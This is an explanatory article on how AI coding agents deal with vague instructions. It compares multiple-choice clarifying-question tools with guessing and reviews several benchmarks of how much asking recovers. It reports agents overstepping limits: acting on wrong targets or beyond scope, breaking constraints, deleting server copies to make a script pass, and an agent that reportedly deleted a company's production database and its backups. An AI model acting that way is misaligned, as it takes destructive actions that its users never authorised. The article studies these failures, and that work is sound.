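# Multiple-choice clarifying questions from AI agents: do they reduce misunderstanding, and what do they leave unchecked?

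## What an agent can do when an instruction is incomplete

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task. It searches, edits files, runs commands, and looks at the results before deciding on the next step. A coding agent does this inside a programmer's own project, based on a request in ordinary language. Such requests tend to be short, and a short request is often underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the agent needs in order to do what the user wants. The agent can then guess, ask an open question, or ask a multiple-choice question. Several coding agents now have a built-in tool for multiple-choice questions, but it is unclear how much these questions reduce misunderstanding or what they leave unchecked.

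### One instruction with four meanings

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up the old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, which a programmer opens to build a feature or fix a bug. Once the work is finished, the programmer merges its changes into the main version. The branch stays until someone deletes it, often both on the programmer's machine (a local branch) and on a server the team shares. Projects accumulate dozens of branches that nobody needs, so the request is ordinary, but it could mean at least four things.

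| | What the user wants deleted | Probability | Does the agent think of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Merged local branches | 0.5 | Yes |
| B | Merged branches, on the shared server too | 0.25 | Yes |
| C | Every branch untouched for 90 days | 0.1 | Yes |
| D | Only the user's own branches | 0.15 | No |

The probabilities are invented, only to make comparisons exact. Each represents the share of people typing these exact words who would intend that meaning. The agent does not know the probabilities. It has looked through the project, come up with A, B and C, and correctly judged A the most likely, but it has not considered that the user might care who created a branch.

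A wrong guess would do more harm in some cases than in others. Deleting a merged local branch loses little, because its changes are already in the main version. B affects the server that colleagues depend on. C can destroy unfinished work, since a branch untouched for 90 days may hold unmerged changes.

### Guessing, asking openly, and offering a list

The agent's first possible course is a silent assumption, a guess that fills the gap and that the agent acts on without telling the user. Here it would delete the merged local branches and report that the clean-up is done. On the fictitious numbers this matches what the user wanted half the time. (If the agent first announced that it was reading "old" as "merged and local", the guess would still be a guess, but the user would have a chance to object.)

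The agent can also ask a clarifying question, one that asks what the user wants. In its free-text form the user answers in their own words, and the question might look like this:

> Which branches should I delete?

A user who means D can type "just mine". But the question doesn't prompt the user to think about the server, and a reply such as "the merged ones" would fit both A and B.

A structured question puts a short list of answers under the same words:

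> Branches: Which branches should I delete?
>
> 1. Merged, local only – branches on this machine whose changes are already in the main version
> 2. Merged, local and server – the same branches, and their copies on the shared server
> 3. Inactive for 90 days – every branch without a change in the last 90 days, merged or not
> 4. Other – type your own answer

The first three lines are the option set. They separate A from B, which the reply "the merged ones" failed to do, and together they cover 0.85 of the probability. The remaining 0.15 is the probability that the user means D. No line matches D, so that user would have to enter it in the "Other" field.

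### The parts of a structured question

The layout above follows AskUserQuestion, a tool in Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build their own applications on the agent, describes the tool's parts and limits. Each question has a full text, a header of at most 12 characters ("Branches" in the example), and two to four options, each with a label and a description. Developers can turn on previews, which show a small mock-up of each option when the user is choosing between, for example, page layouts or colour schemes. Another setting determines whether the user can select more than one option. The agent can ask one to four questions in a single call, so a call can list at most sixteen options.

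Whether a question allows one selection or several affects how easily a user can combine options. A user who wants the merged local branches plus anything idle for 90 days has to type that answer if only one selection is allowed, but can give it with two key presses if several are.

Claude, the language model inside the agent, writes both the questions and the options. The developer's application displays them and cannot add questions of its own. It sends back the original questions with the label the user chose for each. After the branch question, for example, the agent would receive its own wording, "Merged, local only", as the user's answer.

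Claude generates two to four options, and Anthropic tells developers to add "Other" after them because the ready-made answers will not always cover what people want. Developers are also told to return the user's typed text rather than the word "Other". In Claude Code, the user can type into an "Other" row or a notes field. Anthropic says the program relays this text in neutral wording so that Claude follows it, even when it is a request to wait or to explain something first. According to a newer version of the developer guide, an application may also let the user dismiss all the questions and type a general reply that answers none of them in particular, such as "show me the list of branches first".

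Anthropic says the tool is meant to make the agent's decisions match the user's preferences rather than its own guesses. Claude Code uses it most in plan mode, where the agent studies a project and gathers requirements before it changes anything. By default, a question stays open until the user answers it. On longer tasks, the main agent may start a subagent, a helper that does part of the work, but subagents do not have the tool. If the main agent passed the branch clean-up to a subagent, the subagent could not ask the user the question above.

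Other agents have similar tools. Google's command-line agent has one called ask_user. According to Gemini CLI's *Ask User Tool*, it also takes one to four questions with two to four options each, though the header can be up to 16 characters long. It differs in letting the agent choose the type of each question, which is multiple choice by default but can be free text or yes/no. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has a tool of the same name. According to LangChain's *ASK USER TOOL DESCRIPTION*, it supports single and multiple selection, both with a free-form "Other", and lets the agent mark a question as optional.

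Tzolov (2026), in *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)*, presents a version for Java programmers that is openly modelled on Claude Code's and works with models from several companies. In his demonstration, someone asks a travel assistant which EU country to visit next, and the assistant asks about interests (several answers allowed), season (one answer) and budget before it recommends Portugal, Greece and Slovenia. The limit on questions is a design choice that varies between tools. Spring AI Community's *AskUserQuestionTool* allows up to ten questions at a time, still with two to four options each, while OpenClaw's *Ask user*, for another agent, allows at most three. It reserves them for decisions that belong to the user, and excludes routine confirmation and anything the agent could work out from the request, the code or a sensible default. OpenClaw, too, withholds the tool from subagents.

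### Ambiguity and missing information

The branch instruction is ambiguous because all four of its meanings make sense and the agent could carry out any of them. If a user instead writes "delete the branches on my list" and attaches no list, the agent has nothing to choose between and cannot do the task until it gets or finds the list.

Pu, Lee and Denton (2026), in *LHAW*, make the same distinction. A request has semantic ambiguity when it has several valid interpretations, each of which might satisfy the user, and it is underspecified when it lacks information without which the task will fail or very probably fail. (The wider sense of "underspecified" covers both.) They then built a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing agents. They took well-specified tasks from three existing agent benchmarks, identified the information an agent would depend on, and removed some of it or made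 it vague. When they ran agents on the altered tasks, they classed a gap as outcome-critical if the agents consistently failed without clarification, divergent if results varied from run to run, and benign if the agents succeeded anyway. After discarding variants that had become different tasks, they had 285 underspecified tasks.

Sorting by consequences means that nobody has to judge from the wording alone whether a gap matters. It also makes the label depend on what the writer meant, as well as on the instruction itself. If the writer in the branch example meant A, the instruction might well be labeled benign, because A is the obvious guess. If the writer meant D, the same five words would probably be labeled outcome-critical, because no agent that overlooks D would guess it. A real agent sees only the five words, so it can't tell which label applies.

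To measure how much asking helps, Pu and colleagues gave the agents a simulated user, a language model that has the full task description and uses it to answer the agent's questions. Many benchmarks of clarifying questions work this way. A simulated user always has an answer, but a person who asked for a clean-up may never have thought about the shared server. Tests with simulated users are therefore a different kind of evidence from experiments with people who use AI systems. Older research on surveys and human judgement is a third kind. It covers people who answer questions, but not agents that then act on the answers.

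### Asking what the user wants, and asking for permission

Agents also stop to ask whether they may take a named action. In the branch example such a permission request could look like this:

> Allow this command? git branch -d login-form search-fix

The command deletes two local branches. A user can approve it without having told the agent what "old" means, and a user who picks "Merged, local only" from the structured question has not seen any branch names. Users specify an aim when they answer the clarifying question and approve a particular step when they grant the permission request.

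In Claude Code, permission requests and clarifying questions reach a developer's application through the same mechanism, which halts the agent until a reply arrives. The reply to a permission request is "allow" or "deny", possibly with changes to the command, while the reply to a clarifying question is an answer. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the agent can use AskUserQuestion without permission but needs permission to run commands with Bash, except for a set of read-only commands. When the program prompts for each step, the user therefore sees first the question about branches and then the request to delete them. On several subscription plans, however, Claude Code starts in a mode in which an automatic classifier decides most permission requests for the user. In that mode, the clarifying question may be the user's only chance to intervene before the agent deletes the branches.

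A dialog's appearance doesn't reliably show whether an agent is asking for permission or clarification. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the technical reference for programs that connect to OpenAI's coding agent, describes a request for user input that can present "Accept", "Decline" and "Cancel" when a connected app is about to do something with side effects. This is a permission request in the form of a multiple-choice question. Gemini CLI's examples for its ask_user tool include a yes/no question about whether to deploy the application now, which is also closer to asking for permission than to asking what the user meant.

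### Misunderstanding, unsanctioned action and unvetted assumption

A misunderstanding is a difference between what the user wants and what the agent thinks the user wants. An unsanctioned action is one whose target or scope the user did not authorise. An unvetted assumption is something the agent treats as settled but the user never considered, including anything a question or its options presuppose. For example, both versions of the branch question are about which branches to delete, so they presuppose that cleaning up means deleting, when it could also mean archiving old branches.

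Any of these failures can occur alone. Suppose a user has thought the matter through, prefers deletion to an archive, and wants the merged branches gone from both the machine and the server, which is meaning B. The user reads the list and intends to press 2, but presses 1. The agent now mistakenly believes that the user wants A. It does only half the job, but every branch it deletes is one the user wanted gone, and it relies on nothing the user had not considered.

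Suppose an equally careful user wants A and picks it, and the agent records the answer correctly. Later, a script reports that the local branches don't match those on the server, and the agent deletes the server copies to make the script pass. The agent knew what the user wanted, and the user had seen the option that included the server and not chosen it, but the agent still took an unsanctioned action.

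The unvetted assumption is the hardest to notice because it can leave no trace. A less careful user also wants A, picks it, and gets it. This user never thought about an archive, and would have said "no, delete them" if the agent had asked. The agent understood the request and stayed within it, but it was right about the archive only by luck. Given the same question, a colleague who would have wanted the archive would also have missed the assumption.

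All of them can also happen together. If the user means D and the agent assumes A without saying so, the agent pursues the wrong goal, it decides whose branches to delete without the user ever considering that this was in doubt, and it may delete local copies of a colleague's branches that the user meant to keep.

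## The case for acting without asking, and what silent assumptions cost

A clarifying question takes the user's time and can stall the whole task. Claude Code leaves a question open until the user answers, so someone who requests the branch clean-up and then goes to lunch may return to find nothing deleted and the agent still waiting for an answer about what "old" means. If the agent had guessed meaning A, the job would have an even chance of being finished by now.

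### When a guess is cheaper than a question

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, *h* the harm from a wrong guess (including the time it takes to notice and repair it), and *c* the harm from an interruption. If the user's answer always resolved the agent's uncertainty, asking would cause harm *c*, while guessing would cause harm (1 − *p*)*h* on average. The agent should then guess whenever (1 − *p*)*h* is smaller than *c*.

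Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an interruption takes five minutes and that restoring wrongly deleted local branches takes two minutes if they were already merged. With *p* at 0.5, guessing loses one minute on average, so the question isn't worth asking. But if a wrong guess would destroy a day (480 minutes) of unmerged work, the agent should ask unless it is about 99% sure.

Some evidence suggests that interruptions slow work down, though it concerns permission requests rather than clarifying questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that team and enterprise customers who leave most of those requests to Claude Code's classifier ("auto mode") ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project). This is the company's own figure, and people who choose auto mode may have been more productive to begin with. Permission prompts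 can also arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, and users approve 97% of them. An agent that asks one question at the start of a task interrupts far less.

A guess can also be safe because the gap doesn't matter. Asking about the gaps that Pu and colleagues classed as benign would have taken time and changed nothing.

In other cases the agent can find the missing information itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 sessions between real users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Users supplied some of these in later messages, but the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful additions from the project.

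Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. In Liu and colleagues' main example, checkout in an online shop keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would charge the customer twice. The user hasn't realised this, so an agent that reads the logs will do better here than one that asks.

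Agents often miss information that is available to them. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from code, records or experiments. The opening instruction covered at most two of the five. The agents were told to treat the instruction as evidence and to investigate, yet the first-attempt completion rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with a full specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The tasks are deliberately severe, so the drop should be smaller for ordinary requests. Still, in 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers audited, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never made an edit to fix it.

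### Reversible mistakes, and OpenAI's advice to proceed

The remaining argument for proceeding is that a user can correct reversible work later. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* builds this into the starter prompt it recommends to developers. The prompt tells the agent to have a "bias to action", to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions, and not to end its turn with clarifying questions "unless truly blocked". It also forbids destructive Git commands that the user has not requested or approved, and tells the agent to stop at once and ask if it notices unexpected changes in the project. In terms of the inequality, the prompt has the agent guess while *h* is small and stop when *h* might be large.

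OpenAI tuned this prompt partly on internal tests, with bias for action as one of the goals. The OpenAI guide recommends that people who run such tests give the agent more autonomy, but says that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". A test without a user rewards an agent for continuing without asking, because nobody is there to answer its questions.

Even when work is reversible, correcting a mistake can take several rounds, and all of that time counts toward *h*. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a simulated user described what had gone wrong after each failed attempt, such as an order charged twice, and the agent tried again. The frontier models fixed 45% of the reported problems on the next attempt and 15% on the one after that, leaving 40% unfixed after both. The most common failure was repairing the reported case without finding the rule behind it.

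### Acting, then listing the assumptions

A better version of this position has the agent act first and then tell the user what it assumed. An earlier guide, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, offers developers a prompt along these lines. It tells the agent not to ask people to confirm assumptions because "you can always adjust later", and to document each assumption once the work is done. After the branch clean-up, such a report might read:

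> I deleted 14 merged local branches. I took "old" to mean merged, and did not touch the server or any unmerged branch. You can restore any of them using the commit IDs below.

The user spends a few seconds reading the stated assumption instead of stopping to answer a question, and someone who meant B can now ask the agent to delete the server copies too. As long as restoring a branch is easy, stating the assumption seems better than guessing silently in every way except that it makes the agent's report longer.

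But the agent can list only the assumptions it knows it made. A report of what it did can expose assumptions it overlooked. In the example, the agent never thought of D (only the user's own branches), so it won't list "I assumed you meant everyone's branches." A user who meant D would find the names of the 14 deleted branches more useful than the list of assumptions, because a colleague's branch among them would reveal the mistake.

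A list also comes too late if an action can't be undone. OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, recommends that the agent make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. The agent should stop to clarify only if the scope changes significantly, it is blocked, the user has a decision to make, or the next step is irreversible or destructive. The guide also describes a tool that lets the agent ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with this tool could ask about the server while it sorts through the local branches, which would reduce *c*.

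### How often agents overstep when instructions are vague

All of this advice leaves the agent to judge whether its assumption is reasonable and whether a mistake would do serious harm. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement on operations work (maintaining software and the systems that run it). Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as rolling back a release, silencing an alert or deleting stale branches. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

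They wrote one fully explicit instruction for each family and then varied its wording along three axes:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a clearly stated action to wording that leaves the agent to work out what the user wants done.
- **Target** also has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, meaning how far the damage from a mistake would spread, has two levels. The instruction places the work either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, the live one that customers use.

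Each instruction has 32 versions (4 × 4 × 2), for 2,208 prompts in all. The environment and the correct action stay the same across an instruction's versions, so differences in behaviour should come from the wording.

A program scored each run by comparing the environment before and after it. A run counted as "wrong target" if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and as "over scope" if the agent's action was broader or more destructive than the task required. A run could count as both. It was a safe success only if the agent carried out the intended action and made neither error.

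The researchers tested five pairings of a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, including those where they asked or stopped. The paper's abstract gives the higher range for "runs" in general, but the body of the paper gives it for "acted runs", and the detailed results confirm that this is correct.

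| Harness and model | Acted | Asked | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as share of acted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

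DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83.0% of runs and hardly ever asked, so it had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps. It would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only finished tasks.

Vague targets did the most damage. When the instruction named its target in full, 67.9% of the runs where the agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 8.6%, and the share of those runs on a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague intent had a milder effect, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can often work out what the user wants done if the target is unique, but has to pick a target if "the old one" fits several objects. In the logs, it chose something plausible from the surrounding files and acted on it.

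This result is partly arithmetic. If a phrase fits five objects equally well, a guess is right one time in five, however capable the model is. The useful finding is that agents often guessed anyway. Even with the vaguest targets, the most cautious pairing acted in 36.4% of runs. Vague instructions do not explain every overstep, since agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs where they acted on an instruction that named the target in full.

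Warnings about severe consequences made almost no difference. Across all pairings, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when told the work was on a contained system and in 64.0% when told it was on a shared or production one. By the inequality above, agents should require a higher *p* before guessing when *h* is larger, but these agents did not.

Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask when they can see that a fact is missing. "Which of these branches do you mean?" is an obvious question when three branches fit the description, and agents did ask more often as targets became vaguer. The word "production" signals danger but doesn't point to a missing fact. The results for vague intent fit the same explanation. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level of intent and 63.1% at the third level, but only 49.6% at the vaguest, perhaps because there was nothing definite left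 to ask about. The test of blast radius is weaker than the others because it has only two levels and only the wording changed between them, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files in both.

The harness also affected how often an agent asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own harness but 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. The researchers suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference, but they didn't test this separately.

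Ji and colleagues measured the overstep rates with confirmations switched off, so agents ran every command without approval. Codex normally asks before it edits files outside the project or runs commands that need the network, and OpenAI says it always asks before making a connected-tool call that the tool marks as destructive. These prompts would have stopped some of the oversteps if the user had noticed the wrong target. The tests also used simplified containers and tasks with only one correct action, and none of the three models is among the strongest available now. The rates describe how often these agents overstep when nobody is checking and do not predict accident rates at companies that keep the checks on.

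### Complete and incomplete instructions compared

Newer models have the same problem. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or producing a sales report, and each task had one complete instruction and six incomplete ones. In the incomplete instructions, the goal, the context (which sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran in each of four harnesses, three times per instruction, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and kept to the constraints in the complete instruction.

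| Instruction | Completed | Kept to constraints | Success | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

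Success fell from 76.5% to between 0.0% and 33.7%, but guessing does not account for all of that drop. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so a run where it sensibly asked and waited usually counted as a failure. When the goal was missing, about 30% of all runs contained a question and did not succeed. The overstep figures in UnderspecBench do not have this problem, because an agent that asks and stops has not crossed a boundary.

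The results for constraints are more worrying because the agents usually finished the job, so a user who looked only at the output would have had little reason to complain. With ambiguous constraints, agents completed 72.3% of runs but broke a constraint in more than half of those. They also asked about constraints least often. As with the warnings about production systems, a missing prohibition doesn't make the task look incomplete.

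The 0.0% for missing constraints overstates the problem. In the scheduling task, the complete instruction bars the agent from opening a protected profile and a validation packet. The version with missing constraints drops this ban and tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful", so an agent that follows the instruction fails the test. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because it still forbids clearly secret material, although it describes the two restricted tools as part of the final submission.

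All 20 pairings of model and harness did worse with incomplete instructions. Their success rates ranged from 35.4% to 88.9% with complete instructions and averaged 4.9% to 30.6% across the incomplete ones. The best and worst pairings on incomplete instructions used the same harness, NanoBot, with GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-Luna respectively. GPT-5.6-Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna had the two highest average success rates of the five models on complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth on incomplete ones, so a developer can't assume that an agent that does well on clear tasks will also do well on vague ones.

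Proceeding without asking didn't save computation either. Agents used about 69% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) when the context was ambiguous than when the instructions were complete. Huang and colleagues think some of the extra tokens went to finding and comparing possible sources. One sentence from the user could have replaced some of that search, but whether asking would have been worthwhile depends on how much the user's time is worth.

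### The PocketOS deletion

In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reportedly deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS. According to Ji and colleagues, who cite the public AI Incident Database, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. It acted on production instead, deleting the database and its volume-level backups and disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS's system.

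Ji and colleagues present this as a case of missing scope. The user meant the staging environment, but the instruction did not confine the agent to it. That can be only part of the explanation. If the agent mistook production for staging, it may have seen no reason to ask. If it knew the difference, the task already indicated which environment the user meant. A more explicit instruction, such as "touch nothing outside staging", might have helped in either case. But the agent also had access to delete both the database and the backups, and tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion however it read its instructions.

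The incident also shows the limit of acting first and listing the assumptions later. "I assumed this was the staging database" is a useful note after a reversible change, but it could not have undone this one. For high-risk commands, Ji and colleagues propose a check in the operating system that blocks the command or requires confirmation from outside the agent, so that protection does not depend on the agent deciding to ask.

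## How much asking recovers, whatever the form of the question

Agents in AM-BENCH got no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues' results can't show how much an answer would have helped. In the experiments below, other researchers tested this by giving agents an incomplete task and a simulated user, rather than a person, to question. Asking helps in most of these tests, often a great deal, but agents rarely recover all the performance they lost to the missing information. They ask about the wrong thing, stop too early, or misread the reply.

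### The standard test

The usual test starts from a complete task. Researchers remove some of the information and measure how often the agent succeeds in three conditions: with the incomplete instruction and nobody to ask (*N*), with the same instruction and a simulated user (*Q*), and with the complete instruction (*C*). The share of the loss that asking recovers is then

(*Q* − *N*) / (*C* − *N*).

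In the branch example, the complete instruction might be "clean up the old branches, but only the ones I created". The agent sees only the first five words, while the simulated user has the whole sentence and replies "only mine" if the agent asks which branches to delete. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time with the short instruction, 50% when it can ask, and 80% with the whole sentence. Asking has then recovered half of the 60 percentage points lost by shortening the instruction. The other half is lost because the agent didn't ask the right questions or didn't use the replies properly. The 20% of runs that fail even with the whole sentence fail for reasons unrelated to asking.

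### How much of the loss comes back

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent receives a folder of starter material and an incomplete request for new software, then questions a simulated client that has the full requirements. It can ask any number of questions, but once it stops, it has to build the software without further help.

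The researchers then give the agent two scores. The implementation score is the percentage of tasks in which the finished software passes every acceptance test. For the clarification score, a separate copy of the agent answers questions about what the client wants (512 across all tasks), and a language model marks each answer as correct (1), partially correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). The copy that builds the software never sees these questions, because they could reveal a requirement it had missed.

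| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

All of these scores come from agents that could ask questions. The researchers ran the other two conditions only on the two cheapest models:

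| Model and score | No questions | Questions | Complete requirements | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, implementation | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, clarification | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, implementation | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, clarification | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 62% |

Asking therefore recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss. Complete information may also help more than a better model. Luna, which costs about 10 cents per task, completed 75 of the 100 tasks when it had all the requirements. GPT-6 Astra, which costs more than $5 per task, completed 67 after questioning the client. The gap is within the margin of error, but Astra is a much stronger model and would normally be well ahead.

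The scores of 5% and 6% without questions exaggerate how badly the agents misunderstood their clients. A task fails if a single test fails, and the tests call the software in a fixed way, so the agent has to know details like the exact inputs and outputs. Nobody could guess all of these, and the agents had been instructed to ask. Luna's software met 37.5% of the individual requirements with no questions, 82.7% with questions and 93.2% with complete requirements. On that measure, asking recovered about 81% of the loss.

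In LHAW, Pu and colleagues made the same comparison with models from late 2025, counting a task as done if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The results varied widely with the kind of work:

| Benchmark | Complete | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using online tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
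| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, asking recovered 56% of the loss. On the other two benchmarks it recovered 19% and 33%, but these figures are rough because some of the original tasks there appear in several incomplete versions.

The gains varied partly with how often the agents asked. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and didn't improve. But GPT-5.2 also asked in 87% of its runs on TheAgentCompany and gained only 6.5 points, so something other than a failure to ask limited its improvement there.

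The gains were largest when the missing information mattered. On the MCP-Atlas tasks whose gaps Pu and colleagues classed as outcome-critical, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70%. On the tasks with benign gaps, it rose from 90% to 100%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85%. There were only 20 benign tasks, so each of these two changes amounts to two tasks.

### Agents stop asking too early

Agents in SWE-Clar could ask unlimited questions, but they usually chose to start building while much was still missing. By then, the client had fully disclosed an average of 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, excluding unusually short and long conversations. Agents could work out some of the rest from the project folder. If an agent asked for the entire specification, the client asked which part it wanted to discuss, so the agent had to know roughly what it was missing.

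*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied early stopping more directly. It tested agents that turn ordinary requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. A request to "rank the products", for example, may not specify whether to rank by sales or by price. The study used 171 such requests, with an average of 3.6 known ambiguities each. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 22.8% correctly without interaction and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question a simulated user. Even then, it found only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities on average.

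They then told the agent how many questions to ask. With a budget of two questions it got 64.9% right, and with ten it got 88.9%. More questions clearly helped, but many of the extra ones were wasted. At a budget of ten, the agent asked on average:

- 4.8 questions that matched a known ambiguity,
- 2.9 that the user could answer but that made no important difference, and
- 1.8 that the user could not answer.

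(These add up to 9.5 because the agent sometimes asked fewer than ten.) Since a request had only 3.6 known ambiguities on average, some of the 4.8 useful questions must also have been about the same ambiguity. The agent did better when it could choose how many questions to ask. It then asked 2.3 on average and got 74.3% right, nearly ten points more than when it had to ask two every time, evidently because it could ask more about the requests that needed it.

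Telling the agent to write a ranked list of questions before asking them did not solve the problem. On average, it planned 4.1 questions and asked 3.3. After a few replies, or after finding something in the database, it became confident and went ahead without asking the rest. An agent that received the database contents at the start asked fewer questions than usual and did slightly worse.

The researchers' remedy, PlanPool, keeps the planned questions in a list outside the conversation. The agent can add or drop questions, but it can't submit its query until the list is empty. This raised the average number of questions from 2.3 to 4.2 and accuracy from 74.3% to 81.3%. On a second set of 225 requests, PlanPool again led the agent to ask about more of the ambiguities, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%.

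Accuracy can stay the same because agents often guess right. In 40.4% of the first set of requests, the ordinary agent gave the correct answer without asking about every ambiguity. PlanPool reduced this to 32.2%. A benchmark that checks only the answer counts these lucky, unstated assumptions as successes.

The 88.9% is also a best case. The researchers kept only requests that the agent could answer once every ambiguity was resolved, so poor SQL would rarely cause a wrong answer.

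Agents that search the web have similar trouble. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, a benchmark from Tencent and Tsinghua University with 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese. Each task is a chain of steps, some of them ambiguous, such as when a description fits several people or the user has a fact wrong. At each step the agent can search, ask or answer. If it asks a useful question, the simulated user gives it a prepared clue.

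The best of eleven models, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks. Removing the ambiguities raised the success rate by 27 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. One wrong guess can make a whole chain of steps fail, which helps explain why Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of the steps right but finished only 39.8% of the tasks.

At ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed straight away and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. DiscoBench interprets the repeated searching as a sign that the agent noticed the ambiguity but didn't raise it with the user. These figures can't show how much asking improved the odds of success, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly where the ambiguity was easy to see and resolve, and searched longest where the step was hard.

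The timing of questions also matters. Li and colleagues let the two cheap models in SWE-Clar keep questioning the client while writing the software. Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that late answers kept overturning earlier decisions until the agents lost track of which assumptions still held. Stronger models might do better.

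Asking early partly matches when clients state their requirements. In the real Upwork conversations behind the tasks, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that asks questions only before it starts work would have to draw out the rest earlier than they came up in those conversations.

### Which questions help

Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in every LHAW run that contained a question. A run could have several:

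| Model | Poorly put | Too many questions | Too few questions | Misread the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 15% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 22% | 25% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 8% | 31% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 38% | 21% | 30% |

"Poorly put" questions are mostly compound questions, which ask several things at once. An agent cleaning up branches might ask, "Which branches should I delete, should I include the server, and do you want a backup?" A person may well answer one part and forget the others. A simulated user can reply to every part it has information for, so compound questions probably do less harm in these tests than they would in practice. GPT-5.2 asked compound questions in nearly every run and still gained as much from asking as any model on MCP-Atlas, and more than any other on SWE-Bench Pro.

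Asking too little is more closely associated with failure than asking about the wrong part of the task. The judge found that the agent asked too little in 26% of all runs with questions and in 48% of those that failed. It found questions about the wrong part of the task in 41% and 58%, respectively. This doesn't prove that better questions would have made those runs succeed, since a harder task may also have more to ask about.

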